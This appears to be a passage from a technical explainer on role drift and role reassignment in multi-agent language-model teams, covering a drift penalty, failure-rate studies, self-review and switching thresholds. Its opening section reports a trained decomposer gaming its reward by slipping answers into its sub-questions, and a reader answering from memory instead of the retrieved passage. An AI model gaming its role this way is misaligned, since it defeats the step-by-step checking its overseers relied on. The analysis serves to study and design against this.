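In the first team, a decomposer splits a hard question into simpler ones, and a much smaller model, the solver, answers them. The decomposer can read the supporting passages but isn't supposed to work out the answer. During training, it learned to put the answer into its sub-questions. For instance, it might ask whether a composer was born in Austria rather than where he was born, so the solver only has to copy the answer.

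In the second team, a reader is supposed to answer yes-or-no questions from a passage that a search tool retrieves. The researchers tested whether it relied on the passage by changing the facts in it. For example, if the passage is edited to put Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California, a reader that relies on it should change its answer. Training made the reader more likely to answer from memory.

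The researchers then added a penalty, Role Anchor, that discourages drift. For each possible next token, it compares the probability the model gives with its role instructions and with neutral instructions:

u = log p(token | role instructions) − log p(token | neutral instructions).

This measures how strongly the instructions push the model toward that token. Role Anchor penalizes training that changes the pattern of these pushes, but leaves the model free to improve in other ways. The table compares the teams near the end of training:

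| Team | Measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and solver | Correct final answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| | Sub-questions containing the answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Search and reader | Correct final answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| | Correct answers after the passage changed | 58.9% | 86.9% |

Before training, the first team got 24% of questions right. Training raised this by 31 points without the penalty and by about 6 points with it. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the improvement disappeared when the decomposer kept to its role. That figure is an average over three training runs and varied widely between them (plus or minus 19 points). Calculating it from the overall averages instead gives 82%.

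Drift was a large improvement for a user who only wants correct answers. It may have corrected a poor division of labor, since the researchers deliberately paired the decomposer with a solver too weak for many of the questions. Given this result, a designer might have the decomposer do the whole job.

Whether drift is a problem depends on why the team had separate roles. A search tool is useful when facts change, and a reader that answers from memory will miss the change. If the decomposer does the solver's work, nobody can check the reasoning step by step or share the sub-questions among several cheap solvers. Preserving the reader's role lowered accuracy by about 7 points, which could be worthwhile if the documents change often. In a separate comparison, a very mild penalty raised the reader's accuracy from 34% to 41%. But this is weak evidence that enforcing roles improves accuracy, because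 training without a penalty achieved 44.7% in the main experiment.

Drift also complicates failover, because a drifted agent's role description no longer covers everything it does. If the trained decomposer crashed and the orchestrator replaced it with one that followed the written role, the team could lose most of the accuracy it had gained in training, because the solver would have to answer questions it had never been able to answer.

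The two studies disagree less than their results suggest. ATC deals with drift that arises by accident in long conversations, where a message from the wrong agent can mislead every agent that reads it, whereas reinforcement learning selects the kinds of drift that raise the final score. Some of EntCollabBench's tasks also depend on permissions and approvals, so staying in role is part of succeeding at them. That can't fully explain the difference, because ATC also did better on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software and only the result counts.

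### How common role faults are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used classification of team failures. Human experts developed the categories, and a language model then labeled most of the 1,642 logs from seven systems. Agents disobeying their role accounted for only 1.5% of failures. Another 7.4% were task derailment, where the team strays from its goal, with or without an agent leaving its role.

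Verification failures were much more common. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2%, and incorrect verification for 9.1%. When Cemri and colleagues tried to improve ChatDev, a team of software agents, clearer role instructions raised its success by 9.4% and an added verification step by 15.6%.

MAST's 1.5% is a share of failures, whereas ATC's 33% is a share of all turns, including harmless ones, judged against a detailed contract. A tester that suggests a fix might count as out of role under ATC but never appear in MAST.

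*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classified 944 problem reports from developers and users of 21 open-source projects, 36 of them (3.8%) as role issues. Thirty of these were errors in assigning roles. The other six were wrong labels in logs or chat histories, such as a user's message recorded as the assistant's.

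The 3.8% understates how often the assignment of work goes wrong, because the researchers put some related problems in other categories. They counted 62 coordination and handoff issues, in which agents failed to work together or pass on a task properly. They also listed separately the cases where a system chose the wrong agent, and one where an agent could use another agent's tools.

These reports include only problems that somebody noticed and the project later closed, so drift that does no visible damage is unlikely to appear. The selection may also have missed many relevant reports. In a random sample of 500, two reviewers judged 102 to be about multi-agent problems. At that rate, the full collection of 22,848 should contain about 4,700 such reports, but the final set has 944.

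Neither study separates systems that reassign roles from systems that don't. Their figures can't show whether reassignment makes role faults more or less common.

### When the tester checks its own code

Giving the coder's role to the tester can remove an independent check, even if the tester is an excellent programmer. Suppose 10% of new functions are faulty and a separate tester misses 20% of the faulty ones. The team then delivers 2% of all functions with a fault (0.10 × 0.20). If the tester writes the code itself, with the same 10% fault rate, but misses 60% of its own faulty functions, that share triples to 6%.

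This can make a weaker coder the better choice. If the orchestrator gives the coding to the reviewer instead, and 20% of the reviewer's functions are faulty, the separate tester still misses faults in only 4% of all functions. The reviewer's fault rate could rise to 30% before the team did as badly as it does when the tester checks its own code. At that rate, however, the tester would send back 24% of all functions for repair, compared with 4% when it tests its own code, so the team would work more slowly.

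The Hungarian algorithm can't represent this problem directly, because it adds up a separate score for each agent in each role. Agent A might be well suited to coding and to testing, but not to doing both. In the earlier example with two slots per agent, the algorithm gave both roles to agent A. An orchestrator could reject any assignment in which an agent tests its own code, and compare the best remaining assignments.

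#### How well models find their own errors

The 60% in this example is an assumption, and the measurements are less clear-cut. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all 30 pieces. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original session or in a new one. Models from two other companies also reviewed them.

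Starting a new session made little difference. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had argued that separating the sessions helps because models tend to approve their own work. The later analysis, which uses the same data except for one run of doubtful origin, gives that claim much less support.

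Using a second model made more difference. Two reviews by the original model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by each model found 56.7%. If 10% of functions were faulty and these rates applied, two reviews by the same model would miss faults in about 5.7% of all functions, and the mixed pair would miss them in about 4.3%. This improvement is much smaller than the threefold difference in the example above.

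The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from the two models being different. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

The data also have serious gaps. The records of the original model's reviews don't include its raw output. Song excluded the doubtful run because 92% of its descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The errors were also planted, so the test doesn't measure how well a model catches its own mistakes. If a coder misunderstands the instructions and then tests the code with the same misunderstanding, it could miss many more faults than these results suggest.

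*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested a process in which one agent answered, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answer, and the first agent revised any rejected answer. A model reviewing its own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Only 15% of its rejections led to a repair, compared with 43% when the reviewer came from a different model family. The outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy, but self-review did not.

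Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, but the answering agent repeated 15 of them anyway. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong. The test was small, as the 35% rejection rate implies only about 50 correct answers. Even so, it suggests that self-testing could waste work as well as let faults through, especially if the orchestrator counted each rejection as evidence against the coder.

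Models don't favor their own work in every kind of checking. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist a correction to their own draft when a program has confirmed that the correction is right. Across four models, this resistance was weak or absent. The paper notes that earlier studies found the bias most clearly when models score or compare the quality of free-form text.

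For the expense team, this favors tests whose results software can check. If the tester has to take over the coding, the orchestrator can keep the tester's earlier tests and prevent it from changing them. The reviewer can then write any new tests from the planner's instructions, without seeing the tester's code. A new session for the tester is easy to start, but Song's evidence suggests it isn't a substitute for a different reviewer.

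### When a switch pays for itself

Each handover uses up time and tokens, so a slightly better coder isn't always worth appointing. The orchestrator should reassign the role only if

g × n > C,

where g is the expected gain per step, n is the number of steps left, and C is the cost of the handover. All three need consistent units, such as steps' worth of useful work.

Suppose the current coder makes 0.60 units of progress per step and a replacement would make 0.75, so g is 0.15. The handover loses 3 units of progress. With 10 steps left, the replacement would gain only 1.5 units, less than the handover loses, so the orchestrator should keep the current coder. With 30 steps left, the gain is 4.5 units and switching is worthwhile. The break-even point is 20 steps. If the coder has crashed and makes no progress, g is 0.75 and the replacement makes up the loss in 4 steps.

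The possibility of a false alarm lowers the expected gain. If there is a 50% chance that the coder is healthy and the replacement would be no better, the expected gain falls to 0.075 per step, and the job needs more than 40 remaining steps to justify the switch. Temporary faults can also lower the gain. If a problem with the model's service will slow the coder for only 10 steps, the replacement gains 1.5 units over that period, however long the rest of the job takes.

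C can also be much higher than 3. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, losing the full log raised the median for successors running on Qwen by 58 steps. At a gain of 0.15 per step, making that up would take nearly 390 steps. A better handover lowers C, which makes more reassignments worthwhile.

The rule leaves out some harms that are harder to measure in steps, such as losing an independent tester. Repeated handovers also make constraint drift more likely. An orchestrator can include rough estimates of these harms in C, or forbid switches that would remove an essential check.

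### Roles that flip back and forth

The orchestrator can only estimate g, because it has to judge each agent's ability from reviews, test results or progress so far, and these estimates vary by chance. Suppose two coders both have a true score of 0.70. On one check, the first coder scores 0.64 and the second 0.75, so the orchestrator moves the role to the second. On the next check, they score 0.78 and 0.69, so it moves the role back.

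If the orchestrator checks after every step and always chooses the higher score, it will switch about half the time, so a 40-step job would have about 20 handovers. At 3 units each, they would use up 60 units, more than the whole job is worth.

One remedy is to require a challenger to beat the current coder by a set margin. Another is to require the challenger to stay ahead for several checks in a row. The table compares these rules, assuming that each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The middle column applies to two equally good coders. In the last column, the current coder's true score has fallen by 0.30.

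| Rule for switching | Average checks between needless switches | Average checks to replace the degraded coder |
|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 2 | 1.0 |
| Lead of 0.20 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Lead of 0.30 | 59 | 2.0 |
| Lead of 0.40 | 427 | 4.2 |
| Any lead, three checks in a row | 14 | 3.1 |
| Lead of 0.20, two checks in a row | 175 | 3.0 |

A larger margin prevents needless switches but leaves a bad coder in place for longer, especially when the decline is mild. If the coder's score falls by only 0.15, replacement takes an average of 7 checks with a margin of 0.30 and 26 with a margin of 0.40. Combining a moderate margin with a second check works fairly well here, because random errors rarely produce a large lead twice in a row. It would work less well if one reviewer consistently misjudged a coder, because the second check would repeat the mistake.

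The switching rule also sets a minimum for the margin. A switch is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds C/n, so with a handover cost of 3, the lead should exceed 0.10 with 30 steps left and 0.30 with 10 left. The orchestrator should therefore require a larger lead as the job nears its end. Noise in the scores is a reason to set the margin above this minimum, particularly early on.

A new coder also needs some protection from being replaced too early. It may spend its first few steps reading files without visible progress, so its recent score will be low. An orchestrator that compares this score with the previous coder's last good scores might switch back just as the new coder is ready to work, and the team would go through two handovers without benefiting from either. A minimum period in the role prevents this, but it also gives a bad replacement more time to do damage.

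Frequent changes of plan may partly explain why periodic reallocation in AgentVerse was usually slower than fixed assignments, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test the cause. MeshHeal already has similar protections, since it averages over several results, requires two bad readings in a row and waits before testing for recovery.

None of these delays should apply to a coder whose process has definitely ended, because there is no noisy score to wait for. They also should not stop the system from temporarily suspending network access right away for an agent that may be leaking the expense file.
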